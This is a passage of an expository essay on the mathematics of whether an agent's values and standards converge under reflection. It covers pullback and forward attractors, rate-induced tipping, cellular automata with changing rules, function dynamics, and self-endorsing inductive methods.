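next x = λx/(1 + |x|)

When λ is below 1, she treats each departure from custom as a probable mistake and shrinks it. When λ is above 1, she treats small departures as insights and enlarges them, but the denominator makes large ones shrink. A nonzero x stays unchanged only if 1 + |x| = λ, so the resting points for λ = 1.5 are 0 and ±0.5. For λ = 1/1.5, the only resting point is 0.

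Now let λ be 1/1.5 in every round before round 0 and 1.5 from round 0 on. The table shows what happens to a person who starts with x = 1, for three starting times.

| Start | x in round 0 | x in round 10 | x in round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds before the switch | 0.0044 | 0.169 | 0.500 |
| 20 rounds before the switch | 0.000075 | 0.0043 | 0.500 |
| 30 rounds before the switch | 0.0000013 | 0.000075 | 0.483 |

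Each row shows forward behaviour, and every row goes to 0.5. Each column shows pullback behaviour, and every column, including the last, would go to 0 if the table continued downward. The pullback attractor is therefore 0 in every round, even though every nonzero start ends at 0.5 or −0.5. It would be wrong to conclude from this attractor that a person will come to accept the customary weight, unless that person already accepts it exactly.

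The value 0.5 cannot belong to any attractor of this process, because attractors consist of complete trajectories and 0.5 has no complete past. To have x = 0.5 in round 0, she must have had x = 3 in the round before. But the earlier rule always gives a result less than 1/1.5, so no value leads to 3. On the full time line, the process has no forward attractor, since 0 is its only complete trajectory and does not attract. If time starts at the switch instead, the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 becomes a forward attractor.

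The attractor is then the whole interval, even though each single start goes to −0.5, 0 or 0.5. Someone who begins at 0.000001 needs about 32 rounds to reach 0.25, and someone who begins closer to 0 needs longer, so after any number of rounds some starts are still on their way to −0.5 or 0.5. Grüne and colleagues require an attractor to attract whole sets of starts together because otherwise an unstable resting point such as 0 could count as part of a set of three attracting points.

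Kloeden and colleagues obtain the same pullback attractor and the same limits when λ rises gradually from 1/1.5 to 1.5 instead of switching suddenly. The values never exceed 1.5 after the first round, but *Forward and Pullback Dynamics of Nonautonomous Integrodifference Equations* (2022) points out that, in general, a bounded region that every path enters and never leaves does not guarantee forward convergence to the attractor inside it.

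Langa and colleagues nevertheless regard pullback attraction as much more natural than forward attraction for systems with a changing rule, partly because fixing the time of observation avoids having to follow sets that move and perhaps grow without bound. That is a good reason for using it to explain the present state of something very old. But a person who began reflecting at twenty has no infinite past, and a claim that her values will settle is about the future. Kloeden and colleagues describe pullback attraction as essentially a concept for the past of a system.

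### Including the source of the change

A skew product handles a changing rule by treating the source of the change as a separate system, called the *driver*. The driver has a state p in a space P and moves by its own fixed law, unaffected by the value. The value moves by a law that depends on p.

In the example, the driver's state can be the entire sequence of λs, past and future, as seen from the present round. Each round shifts the sequence by one place. Two sequences are close if they nearly agree around the present, with a difference n rounds away weighted by 1/2ⁿ. A hundred rounds after the switch, the sequence is 1.5 everywhere except in the remote past, so it is very close to the sequence that is 1.5 throughout. That constant sequence never occurs in the person's history, but the method includes it in P as a limit.

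An attractor now has one set of values Aₚ for each state p of the driver. For every sequence that actually occurs, Aₚ is just 0. For the constant sequence of 1.5, it is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. The union of all these sets therefore includes the places where the person can end up, and Kloeden and colleagues give the general result

dist(φ(n, p, x), union of all Aₚ) → 0 as n → ∞

where φ(n, p, x) is now the value after n rounds from a start at x with the driver at p. This puts the future back into the picture, though the union doesn't tell her whether she is going to 0.5 or −0.5. For that, one still has to follow her actual path.

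The result requires P to be compact, so that any endless sequence of driver states keeps coming close to some state in P. Sequences of λs between 0 and some maximum form a compact space, but the dates of a plain calendar do not, because they increase forever. Using whole sequences as driver states does not give a compact space if the standard recommends 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, because the shifted sequences have no limit. *The Relationship between Pullback, Forward and Global Attractors of Nonautonomous Dynamical Systems* (Cheban, Kloeden and Schmalfuß, 2002) also assumes a compact driver when it gives conditions under which a uniform pullback attractor yields a global attractor for the driver and the driven system together.

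Reflection that revises its own standards fails a more basic requirement. Attraction in a skew product is defined by comparing many starting values under the same history of the driver, which here is the person's standards. If her values influence her standards, the starting values don't share a common history, and using this definition builds in the frozen-sequence error.

The skew product is still useful if the person's standards are part of the driven state and the driver contains only what her values cannot influence, such as a fixed schedule of teachers. If that leaves the driver empty, the ordinary notion of attractor applies to the joint state of value and standard.

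### Forgetting the start without arriving anywhere

Many arguments that values will converge rely on a weaker property than attraction to a place. They show that differences between starting points disappear. Suppose that in round k the person moves halfway to a target of k, so that her target advances by 1 per round:

next x = x + ½(k − x)

Two people who follow the same target from starts of 0 and 8 have these values:

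| Round | Target | Start at 0 | Start at 8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.125 | 2.625 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.063 | 3.313 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.002 | 8.010 | 0.008 |

The difference halves in every round. The gap between target and value also halves, but then the target moves on by 1, so that

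next gap = ½ × gap + 1

which settles at 2. In the long run, both people are at k − 2. Their starting points no longer make any difference, and their common value never stops rising.

An observer might interview the two of them every few years and find their views closer each time. She could correctly infer that their starting points matter less and less, but not that they are approaching a final view. Their views would also grow closer if values keep adapting to a changing society, as Kaj Sotala suggests, provided that both people adapt quickly and live in the same society.

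Whether this agent has an attractor depends on the definition. The path k − 2 attracts every starting point in both the forward and the pullback sense. Langa and colleagues count such a path as a pullback attractor, and in one of their examples the attracting path grows without bound because the term restraining it fades. Kloeden and colleagues require a common bound on all the sets, so by their definition the agent has no attractor. Even without that requirement, the attraction is not uniform, because a person who joins at 0 when the target is at a million has much further to go than one who joins at the beginning.

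Whether a value settles also depends on the scale used to measure it. Let y = x − k be the person's value measured relative to the current target. The rule becomes next y = ½y − 1, which is the same in every round and has an ordinary attractor at −2. So her value settles relative to the target, though x does not. Grüne and colleagues warn that a change of scale that varies with time can destroy stability. In their example, dx/dt = tx, the state 0 is a pullback attractor, but if one measures x in units that grow in proportion to e^(t²/2), every state stays constant, so none attracts the others. Anyone who claims that values converge should therefore name a scale and keep it fixed.

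Forgetting the start has stronger consequences if the targets are bounded. In *Pullback and forward attractors of contractive difference equations*, Huynh and Kalkan (2022) study rules that bring any two states closer together. They assume that over some fixed number of rounds, starting at any time, every distance shrinks by at least a fixed factor. If a boundedness condition also holds, exactly one complete trajectory stays bounded, and it is both the forward and the pullback attractor. The boundedness condition limits how far a given starting value can move over that number of rounds. The advancing target violates it, because a person who starts at 0 moves 50 in one round if the target is at 100 and 500 if it is at 1,000. The alternating teachers satisfy it. Huynh and Kalkan also prove that, for a broad class of rules that repeat on a cycle, the attracting path repeats on the same cycle,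 as her six-year cycle does.

The difference between two people can shrink in every round without vanishing, if the shrinking fades quickly enough. Suppose that in each round k, starting with round 2, both people move 1/k² of the remaining way toward the same fixed recommendation. Their difference is multiplied by 3/4, then 8/9, then 15/16 and so on. These factors are all less than 1, but their product approaches one half, so at least half of the initial difference always remains. Huynh and Kalkan therefore require the product of the factors to go to zero in one of their theorems.

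### Standards that settle and values that do not follow

An agent's standards might change a good deal but eventually settle, in which case the rule fₖ approaches some final rule f. Such a system is called *asymptotically autonomous*. Studying f alone can be misleading, because the agent's values may not go where f would send them.

A person's values may not end up where her final rule would have sent them from the start, because her earlier standards have already moved them. Take Milnor's rule, next v = v²(3 − 2v), as the final rule. It sends a start of 0.4 to 0. But suppose her standard in the first round still recommends 1, and she moves halfway there, to 0.7. The final rule then takes her to 0.784, 0.880 and on toward 1, because that one round put her in the other basin. Her values settle at an attractor of her final rule, but which one depends on her earlier standards as well as her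 starting value.

More surprisingly, the values may never settle, even if every path under the final rule comes to rest. Thieme (1992), in *Convergence results and a Poincaré-Bendixson trichotomy for asymptotically autonomous differential equations*, gives an example in continuous time, where a state approaches a circle and moves round it. On the circle itself, with angle θ, the motion is

dθ/dt = β|sin θ| + z

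dz/dt = −γz

where β and γ are positive constants and z is an extra push that fades away. Once z is zero, the state moves in one direction only and comes to rest at θ = 0 or at θ = 180°, where the sine vanishes. Each resting point attracts states from behind, but a state just ahead of it moves away toward the other one.

Now let z start above zero. As the state approaches a resting point, the remaining angle shrinks roughly like e^(−βt), while the push shrinks like e^(−γt). If β is greater than γ, the push fades more slowly than the remaining angle, so it carries the state past the resting point. From there, the final rule moves the state halfway round to the other resting point, where the same thing happens, so the state keeps going round forever, but more and more slowly.

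The total amount of pushing can be tiny. If z starts at 0.1 and γ = 1, the pushes add up to 0.1 radians, or less than six degrees. The push only has to move the state past each resting point, and the final rule then carries it to the next. Similarly, a person's standards could approach a final form very quickly, and the person could be content with either of two outlooks under that final form, yet still keep moving between them forever.

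Thieme remarks that other authors sometimes set the vanishing term to zero, a shortcut that needs justification. His investigation began with an epidemic model for which, as a colleague noticed, the known theorems did not establish convergence. *Asymptotically autonomous differential equations in the plane* (1994) returns to the question and gives more examples.

The shortcut is safe under conditions that one can sometimes check. An older theorem of Lawrence Markus, which Thieme extends, says that if a bounded path keeps returning close to some point in the basin of a stable resting point of the final rule, it converges to that resting point. The resting points on the circle are not stable in this sense, because a slight push forward sends the state away. Thieme's own result is that every bounded path converges to a resting point if the resting points are isolated, every bounded path keeps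 returning close to at least one of them, and no chain of them closes into a loop. A chain links one resting point to the next when some path of the final rule leaves the first and ends at the second.

Mischaikow, Smith and Thieme (1995), in *Asymptotically autonomous semiflows*, describe where such a path can end up when there are loops. Its long-run states form a chain recurrent set of the final rule, which roughly means that one can return to any state in the set by following the final rule and occasionally making arbitrarily small jumps. On Thieme's circle, one can go all the way round by making small jumps across the two resting points. Where fading changes of standards could leave an agent's values therefore depends on what the final rule permits when combined with small jumps, not only on its resting points.

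Agents that preserve their values are a particularly bad case. If the final rule is next v = v, every value is a resting point and none is isolated. If fading pushes of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... still act on such an agent, it ends up 1 above its starting value, although the final rule alone would not have moved it. Pushes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... also fade to zero, but they move the agent by about 6.5 after a thousand rounds and eventually past any bound.

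By contrast, if a person always moves halfway to a recommendation and the recommendation converges, she converges to the same limit. The gap between her and the recommendation in each round is half the previous gap plus the recommendation's latest move. As those moves shrink to zero, the gap does too.

### Standards that move too fast

An agent's standards may change too quickly for its values to keep up, even if the values start in the right place and the final standards would attract them. Mathematicians call this *rate-induced tipping*. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021), by Sebastian Wieczorek, Chun Xie and Peter Ashwin, covers it for systems with a changing external input. If the input were held fixed at any one value, the system would have certain stable states, with thresholds separating their basins. These states and thresholds move as the input changes. They follow the same path whether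 it changes quickly or slowly, so knowing the path isn't enough to determine whether the system will keep up.

Suppose a person moves halfway to her standard's recommendation in each round, but only if it lies within a distance of 1 from her present value. Anything further away seems absurd to her, and she ignores it. She starts exactly at the recommendation, which then begins to advance by a fixed amount d per round. As long as she follows it,

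next gap = ½ × gap + d

With d = 0.4, the gaps are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, and they approach 0.8. She follows the recommendation indefinitely. With d = 0.6, the gaps are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, so the recommendation moves out of her range on the third step, and she stays at 0.75 permanently.

The recommendation can travel a total distance of 12 in 30 steps of 0.4 or in 20 steps of 0.6, and then stop. The starting and final standards are the same in both cases, and so is every standard's power to attract her. But her value goes to 12 after the slow change and is still 0.75 after the fast one.

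The critical speed is 0.5 per round, at which the gap approaches exactly 1. *Fractals in rate-induced tipping* (2026) describes the traditional examples as having a single critical rate, at which the path approaches an unstable resting point on the boundary between two outcomes. In this person's case, the edge of her range takes the place of that resting point.

How far the recommendation still has to move matters as well as its speed. If it makes only two steps of 0.6, her gap reaches 0.9 and then shrinks to zero. We can find the limits by working backwards. Once the recommendation has stopped, she must be less than 1 behind it to keep up. With one step of 0.6 left, she must be less than 0.8 behind, and with two steps left, less than 0.4. With three steps left, she must be more than 0.4 ahead. So the line between people who will keep up and people who won't depends on the final standard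 and the remaining route. *Rate-Induced Tipping* makes this point about thresholds in general, describing them as anchored at the boundary state of the final system.

For a value on a line that changes in continuous time, we can rule out tipping by checking that each earlier recommendation lies in the basin of every later one, because a value that lags behind stays between old and new recommendations. The check is not enough when revision happens in separate rounds, because a value can jump past the recommendation and land outside its basin. *Rate-induced Tipping in Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2019) gives a one-variable example in which the system passes this check and still tips.

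That work also shows where pullback attraction is useful. The path that has followed the original stable state since the infinite past is a pullback attractor, and it represents an agent who was fully settled before the change began. Whether she tips depends on her forward behaviour, specifically on whether this path ends at the final stable state.

The analysis so far treats the changing standard as an outside input, but the answer can change if the person's value also affects the standard. Suppose outside pressure advances the recommendation by 0.6 per round, while the person moves it back toward her value by a quarter of the gap. Then the next gap is ¼ × gap + 0.6. The gaps are 0.6, 0.75 and 0.788, and they approach 0.8, so she keeps up. Her resistance slows the recommendation to 0.4 per round and raises the critical speed of the outside pressure from 0.5 to 0.75. An observer who recorded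 only the recommendation would see it advance steadily by about 0.4 per round and might never learn how strong the pressure was.

Which notion of attractor one can use depends on what changes the standards and on how they change:

| Condition | Notion that applies | What it says about the values |
|---|---|---|
| Values and standards together follow one fixed law | Ordinary attractor of the pair | Where the pair goes in the long run, which may be a cycle or a line of possible endpoints |
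| Outside events change the standards within bounds, and the rule shrinks all differences at a steady rate | Forward, pullback and uniform attractor, all the same path | The start stops mattering, but the values may keep moving with the standards |
| Outside events change a rule that first shrinks differences and later enlarges them | Pullback attractor, and a forward attractor only in some cases | Where a long past would have led, which may be a place the values now leave |
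| The same, with a compact driver | Attractor of the skew product | A region that contains all the long-run values, though not which part of it an agent reaches |
| The target advances forever at a steady speed and attracts from any distance | Forward and pullback attracting path, if one allows unbounded paths; no uniform attractor | Different starts merge, and the common value never arrives |
| The standards settle | Attractor of the final rule, if the values stay bounded and its resting points are isolated and form no loops | The values settle at one of the final resting points, but earlier standards may decide which |
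| The standards move from one settled state to another, and attract only from nearby | Tracking of the moving stable state, if the change is slow enough | Above a critical speed the values stay behind, even with the same final standards |
| The standards respond to the values | No notion that treats the standards as an outside driver | One has to study values and standards as a pair |

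## Checking whether standards can keep changing forever

An agent whose values and standards have only finitely many joint states must eventually repeat itself, provided that a fixed law determines each next state from the present one and nothing outside intervenes. Suppose the person in the running example measures both her weight for animal suffering and her trust in principles in whole hundredths from 0 to 1. She then has 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible joint states, so within 10,201 rounds she must return to one she has been in before. The same states then follow in the same order, so she goes round a loop forever, or stays where she is if the loop has only one state.

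Her standards may still change in every round, because a loop can pass through many of them. But they can't keep being new.

The number of possible combinations of values and standards, not the number of possible values alone, limits how long the two can change before repeating. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Four cells in a ring can form 16 different rows, so under one fixed rule the ring must repeat a row within 16 steps. If the current row and rule also determine the next rule, the combination of row and rule must repeat within 16 × 256 = 4,096 steps. Before then, the same row can return many times under different rules. Similarly, a person who returns to the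 weight she gave a value ten years ago isn't necessarily repeating a cycle, because she may now hold a different standard.

Most systems repeat long before the limit. For a law picked at random from the possible laws on 4,096 states, the first repeat comes after about 80 steps on average. But an agent with fifty values and ten standards, each in hundredths, has about 10¹²⁰ joint states, so a random law would still take about 10⁶⁰ steps to repeat. *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* calls the biosphere "effectively open-ended" for this reason. The biosphere is finite, and its physical and chemical mechanisms have hardly changed in four billion years, but it has so many possible combinations that novelty shows no clear sign of running out. The counting argument proves that a closed, finite agent eventually repeats itself, but not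 that it does so within any period that matters.

### Rows of cells whose rules vary

Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, used such rows to compare different ways of changing a rule. They divide a system into an "organism", whose rule changes, and an "environment" that influences it. The organism shows *unbounded evolution* if its sequence of rows, or its sequence of rules, takes longer to repeat than any isolated row of the same width could under a fixed rule, a limit of 2ʷ steps for w cells. It shows *innovation* if no isolated row of its width could produce its sequence of rows under any single rule. Open-ended evolution requires both. The innovation condition excludes, for example, a narrow strip of a wide row that follows one fixed rule. Such a strip may go a long time without repeating, but only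 because new patterns keep entering across its edges.

The organism's rule can change in three ways. In the state-dependent version, the next rule depends on the organism's row, its present rule and the environment's row. If a three-cell pattern occurs in the organism, and is at least as frequent there as in the environment, the rule's output for that pattern flips. In the paper's example, only the pattern 101 meets this condition, and flipping its output turns rule 30 into rule 62. In the environment-driven version, the environment's eight cells give the eight outputs of the organism's next rule. In the noise-driven version, each of the rule's eight outputs flips with a probability of one half at every step. In the first two versions, the environment is also a row that updates under a fixed rule, and the organism cannot affect it.

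The organisms were three to seven cells wide. When the organism and its environment have seven cells each, there are about 1.07 billion combinations of starting rows and rules. The team explored 0.039 percent of these, or about 420,000 runs, according to the supplement to the preprint (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016). For three cells each, the same calculation gives about 26,000 runs. The table shows the percentage of runs that were open-ended.

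| Width of organism | State-dependent, environment equally wide | State-dependent, environment 2.5 times as wide | Environment-driven | Noise-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.7 | 0.00047 |

More than 99 percent of the environment-driven and noise-driven runs showed innovation, but most were not open-ended, because they repeated or died down too soon.

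Adams and colleagues conclude that only the state-dependent mechanism keeps working as systems grow. An eight-cell environment under a fixed rule usually starts repeating quickly, and so does an organism that copies its rules from that environment. A wider environment would need a new way to translate its row into a rule, whereas the state-dependent version can compare frequencies at any width.

The numbers support this conclusion less firmly than its wording suggests. With a four-cell organism and an eight-cell environment in both versions, 11.54 percent of the environment-driven runs were open-ended, but only 2.94 percent of the state-dependent ones. State-dependent runs were more often open-ended at seven cells, but at six cells only when the environment was wider than the organism. The noise-driven figure for seven cells represents about two runs. For much wider rows, the preprint has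 pictures of 101-cell organisms but no counts. The effect of the environment's width is clearer, since no state-dependent run was open-ended at any organism width when the environment was half as wide as the organism.

### What an outside environment adds

Adams and colleagues hold that open-ended evolution requires an outside environment, because a finite deterministic system left to itself must repeat. This is correct if one counts joint states, but their threshold of 2ʷ counts only rows, and a closed agent can exceed such a threshold. Suppose a person has two possible weights, 0 and 1, and cycles through four standards in a fixed order. The first three recommend 0, the fourth recommends 1, and she always does what her current standard recommends. Her weights are then 0, 0, 0, 1, repeating every four rounds although she has only two possible weights, and no fixed rule for the weights alone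 could produce this sequence. She therefore exceeds the threshold and innovates without any environment, and fails the definitions only because they require two interacting parts. Her joint states of weight and standard must still repeat within 2 × 4 = 8 rounds.

A finite environment can delay repetition but can't prevent it. If the organism and its environment have four cells each, there are 16 organism states, 256 rules and 16 environment states. That makes 16 × 256 × 16 = 65,536 joint states, so the two together must repeat within that many steps. Similarly, books, friends and events can keep a person's standards from repeating only while they keep supplying something new. Even with an endless supply, the organism has only 256 possible rules, so once all of them have occurred, only their order can be new.

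The noise-driven organisms lost their variety in a different way. In every run, the row eventually became all 0s or all 1s, then only switched between the two at random. All cells in a uniform row have identical neighbours, so any rule gives them all the same next value. The rule keeps changing forever, but none of the 256 rules can make the cells differ again. Similarly, an agent's standards could keep changing long after its values have lost a distinction that none of those standards can restore.

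For three cells, one can calculate how fast this happens. If the cells aren't all alike, each has a different pattern around it. Flipping every output with a probability of one half is the same as drawing a new rule at random. A random rule gives all three patterns the same output, making the row uniform, with a probability of 2/8, or one quarter. Three quarters of the starting rows are not uniform, and three quarters of those stay that way at each step. The share that lasts beyond the eight-step threshold is therefore (3/4)⁹, or 7.5 percent, close to the measured 7.42 percent.

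### A standard applied to its own recommendations

In a cellular automaton, the row and the rule are still different kinds of thing. Kataoka and Kaneko remove this separation in *Functional Dynamics I*. They were interested in language, where a dictionary explains words with other words, and in biology, where genes are both chemicals and rules for other chemicals. The state of their model is a whole function f, which changes by being applied to itself.

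For reflection, we can read f(x) as the weight that a person's standard recommends to someone who now has the weight x. Then f(f(x)) is what the same standard would recommend to someone who had already followed that advice. In each round, she moves every recommendation a fraction ε of the way from the first to the second:

next f(x) = (1 − ε)f(x) + εf(f(x))

The standard stops changing when the next f equals the present f. Subtracting (1 − ε)f(x) from both sides then leaves εf(x) = εf(f(x)), and dividing by ε gives

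f(f(x)) = f(x)

Such a standard would therefore leave unchanged every weight it recommends. Very different standards meet this condition. One might recommend a weight of two thirds to everybody, another might recommend that everybody keep their current weight, and a third might recommend 0 to anyone below one half and 1 to everyone else.

Some changes in this model are irreversible. If f(q) = q, then the next f(q) is (1 − ε)q + εq = q, so a weight that the standard once leaves unchanged stays unchanged forever. Any weight for which the standard recommends q also keeps that recommendation. If two weights receive the same recommendation, they will from then on, because the update depends only on what f recommends for each. *Function Dynamics* (Takahashi, Kataoka and colleagues, 2001) proves that if the starting function is continuous and maps an interval into itself, at least part of it settles,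 and f(f(x)) = f(x) holds on that part.

Milnor's rule x²(3 − 2x), which slightly favours the side a person is already on, settles into an all-or-nothing standard with a jump at one half. With ε = ½, the recommendation for someone at 0.6 rises from 0.648 to 0.682, then to 0.745, and continues toward 1, while the recommendation for someone at 0.4 falls toward 0. Kataoka and Kaneko show that every continuous, increasing starting function ends in steps of this kind, and that ε affects only the speed.

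They also simulated functions that start with a single hump, rx(1 − x), using 4,096 points. About 10¹⁴⁸⁰⁰ functions are possible on that many points, so counting alone doesn't rule out a run that long without a repeat, but the functions they show settled within about a hundred steps. For small r and ε, the final function had at most three values. As these settings increased, the final function first gained fine folds in a few places, then folds within folds beside the flat pieces, and finally had no flat pieces.

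When the folding never ended, the time to settle increased with the number of points. Without any flat pieces, it increased roughly as the square root of that number, so four times as many points took about twice as long. Kataoka and Kaneko infer that with unlimited precision the function would never stop changing, although the changes would keep getting smaller and would not affect the larger structure. A standard of this kind changes forever, but the changes eventually become too small to matter for most practical purposes.

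Part of a standard can also keep changing by large amounts while the rest is fixed. Let ε = ½, and suppose that four recommendations have already settled:

f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1, f(1/3) = 1, f(2/3) = 0

Suppose that for some other weight the standard currently recommends 2/3. The next recommendation is halfway between 2/3 and f(2/3) = 0, which is 1/3. The one after that is halfway between 1/3 and f(1/3) = 1, which is 2/3. The recommendation alternates between these two values forever, although the recommendations it depends on, f(2/3) and f(1/3), never change. *Functional Dynamics II* describes the general mechanism, in which the function generates a second map that updates the function.

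Kataoka and Kaneko give the conditions for cycles of any length. They found a few cycles in simulations that started from a function with one hump, and say that starting functions with several humps often produce cycles. In one example from *Dynamical Networks in Function Dynamics*, plots for steps 1,000 and 1,001 show the whole function alternating between two forms. Takahashi and colleagues add that a settled part can drive other parts in patterns that never exactly repeat, and that the driven parts can drive others in turn. So even if most of an agent's standards have stopped changing, the rest may keep changing.

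### Whether instability must end in lock-in

An informal argument from online debates about AI goals concludes that standards cannot keep changing forever. The argument is that an agent with unstable values will eventually fall into a stable state, because stable states are attractors, and that many of these states are bad. One objection is that ordinary people don't become sociopaths as they age. The reply is that social pressure and a lack of power restrain people but would not restrain a superintelligent agent. Even if the reply is right, it only explains why some agents are more likely than others to fall into a bad state, and doesn't show that any agent must.

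The conclusion doesn't follow for a deterministic agent, because an attractor draws in only the states in its own basin, and the agent may never enter that basin. In the last example, 0 and 1 were resting points throughout, but the alternating recommendation never reached either.

The argument is stronger if chance is involved. If an agent that is still free has a 1 percent chance of locking in at each step, it is certain to lock in eventually. About 5 percent of such agents (0.99³⁰⁰) are still free after 300 steps, and about 4 in 100,000 after 1,000 steps.

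But the chance of locking in may fall over time. If it is 1/(n + 1)² at step n, the share of agents still free approaches one half. The same product preserved half the difference between two people whose steps faded as 1/k². After 300 steps, 50.2 percent are free, and nearly all of these remain free forever. If the chance is 1/(n + 1), the share still free after n steps is also 1/(n + 1), so every agent eventually locks in, but the average waiting time is infinite. If the chance at each step is below 1, lock-in is certain exactly when the chances add up to infinity.

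The argument therefore holds only if the risk doesn't fade too quickly. It doesn't if the agent has finitely many joint states, fixed probabilities of moving between them, and a way to reach a stable state from each of them. Then, from any state, the agent's chance of locking in within some fixed number of steps is at least some fixed positive amount. The noise-driven rows meet these conditions. An agent that learns to recognise dangerous changes might not, because its probabilities change as it learns. But a fading risk is not enough for safety, as the example with a chance of 1/(n + 1) shows.

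For standards to stop changing forever, the stable state must also be permanent. Suppose that an unlocked agent has a 1 percent chance of locking in at each step, and that new arguments or outside shocks release a locked agent with a 0.1 percent chance per step. In the long run, about 91 percent of agents are locked in at any given time, but every locked agent is eventually released.

### Reflection that adds new concepts

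A claim that standards will or won't keep changing should specify whether the agent has finitely many joint states, whether outside events or chance affect it, and how its risk of lock-in changes over time. A closed, deterministic agent with finitely many joint states can keep changing its standards forever only by cycling through the same ones. Any agent that keeps adopting new standards forever needs infinitely many possible standards. Reflection might supply them by adding concepts, such as a concern for ecosystems.

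The number of distinctions an agent draws can grow very slowly and still let it avoid repetition. Each additional yes-or-no distinction doubles the number of joint states, so 20 distinctions allow about a million rounds without a repeat, and 30 allow about a billion. But the number must keep growing, and the agent can't make room for new distinctions by forgetting old ones, so an agent with fixed memory will eventually run out of new standards.

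New states and new standards can also be trivial. In a 2024 discussion paper, Adams and colleagues point out that counting upward always produces a new number, though the mechanism never changes. They write that how a system generates new rules from within is much less well understood. A person whose trust in principles is 1 − 1/n in round n has a new standard every round, but her trust approaches 1 and, rounded to the nearest hundredth, stops changing after round 200.

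They also stress that observers choose the variables used to describe a system. This matters when someone claims to have seen an agent's reflection go in circles. If an observer records only whether a person is vegetarian, an answer must repeat by the third observation, even if her reasons keep changing. Only a repeat of the full joint state shows that a closed, deterministic agent is in a loop.

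Adding concepts can also reduce the risk of lock-in quickly enough for some agents to escape it. Suppose a person draws a new standard at random in each round, and locks in if it gives the same verdict on every kind of case she distinguishes. With three kinds of case and two possible verdicts, her chance of locking in is one quarter per round, as in the row of three cells. If she learns to distinguish one more kind of case in every round, the chance halves each time, and about 58 percent of such people never lock in. If she stays with three kinds, she is certain to lock in eventually. This assumes that new concepts bring no new ways of locking in. Adding a concept such as loyalty to a doctrine could raise the risk, because it might make further revision seem like a betrayal.

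## Testing whether a standard approves of itself

Reflection ends only when the agent has a standard that it sees no reason to replace. Suppose the person in the running example has settled on a weight for animal suffering, and now uses her present standard to decide how far to trust principles. If she arrives at a different share of trust and adopts it, her standard changes and her weight starts to move again. She has reached an endpoint only if she arrives at the share she already has.

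R(s) is the standard that s recommends when an agent uses s to choose among standards. A standard is *self-endorsing* if R(s) = s, and *self-undermining* if it recommends a replacement. An agent that examines its standards and acts on the result can settle only on a self-endorsing one. It could also cycle forever, which requires no self-endorsing standard. An agent that never examines its standards can settle on a self-undermining one.

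The test is circular because it judges a standard by that same standard. Koch calls this difficulty the evaluative lock. The test is still informative because many standards fail it. Philosophers, economists, lawyers and logicians have studied using rules to choose among rules, and depending on the case, they found that none, one, several or all of the rules pass.

### Inductive methods that recommend themselves

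An inductive method is a systematic way of turning evidence into degrees of belief. Such a method can estimate unknown quantities, including the accuracy of inductive methods. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis says that a method C recommends a method C′ if, by C's estimate, no rival of C′ is more accurate. A method is *immodest* if it recommends itself.

Lewis compares this to choosing among consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, where a reader would already need to know which magazine to trust. A magazine's high rating of itself is little reason to trust it. He gives the example of a crystal gazer who used her crystal ball to check that her method was reliable. But anyone who fully trusts a magazine that rates a rival higher should take its advice and switch to the rival. Lewis concludes that immodesty is necessary for "stable trust", but not sufficient.

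He then asks how many methods pass, using a family that Rudolf Carnap had studied. Suppose things come in k kinds, and n_i of the n things observed so far belong to kind i. The probability that the next thing also belongs to kind i is

(n_i + λ/k)/(n + λ)

A larger λ makes the method's probabilities depend less on what has been observed. If there are two colours of ball and someone has seen a single white one, the probability that the next ball is white is 2/3 for λ = 2, close to 1/2 for a very large λ, and 1 for λ = 0.

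Lewis measured accuracy by the average squared error in estimating how common each kind is, and proved that exactly one λ-method is immodest on any given sample. But if the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing, the immodest method is λ = 0. After drawing one white ball, someone using this method is certain that the next will be white, an inference Lewis regards as clearly unreasonable.

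His formula also shows what happens to someone who keeps transferring her trust as her current method advises. If she has no evidence yet about a population of N things, the formula reduces to

next λ = λ(N − 1)/(N + λ)

With N = 16 and a starting λ of 4, the first three transfers lower λ to 3, 2.37 and 1.93. It is 0.72 after ten transfers and 0.03 after fifty. In a population of 1,024, the first transfer only lowers λ from 4 to 3.98, but λ still approaches 0. So by taking reasonable-looking advice at every step, she approaches λ = 0, the one method in the family that jumps to conclusions.

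Lewis kept the requirement of immodesty and blamed the measure of accuracy, or the narrowness of the family. *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* continued the discussion. One proposed repair is to ignore circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out when estimating accuracy. With this change, every λ-method is immodest on any evidence, so the test no longer excludes any.

Whether a forecaster approves of her own forecast can depend on how errors are penalized. Suppose she gives rain a probability of 0.7, and the penalty for announcing a number is its squared distance from the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). She expects a penalty of 0.21 for announcing 0.7, the lowest for any number, and 0.3 for announcing 1, so she endorses her own forecast. If the penalty is the absolute distance instead, she expects 0.42 for announcing 0.7 and only 0.3 for announcing 1, so she recommends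 a forecaster who is certain of rain.

Anyone who claims that a person's moral standard endorses itself also has to say which alternatives it competes with and how she scores them. With inductive methods, there are at least facts about the population that an estimate can be close to, but a person comparing moral standards may come to reject the way she scores them.

### A rule for disagreements about rules

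A rule that gives good advice on most questions may still undermine itself on one. According to conciliatory views of disagreement, a person should move at least a little toward the opinion of a trusted advisor who has the same evidence but disagrees. Elga (2007) argues in *How to disagree about how to disagree* that these views can give incoherent advice when people disagree about how to respond to disagreement.

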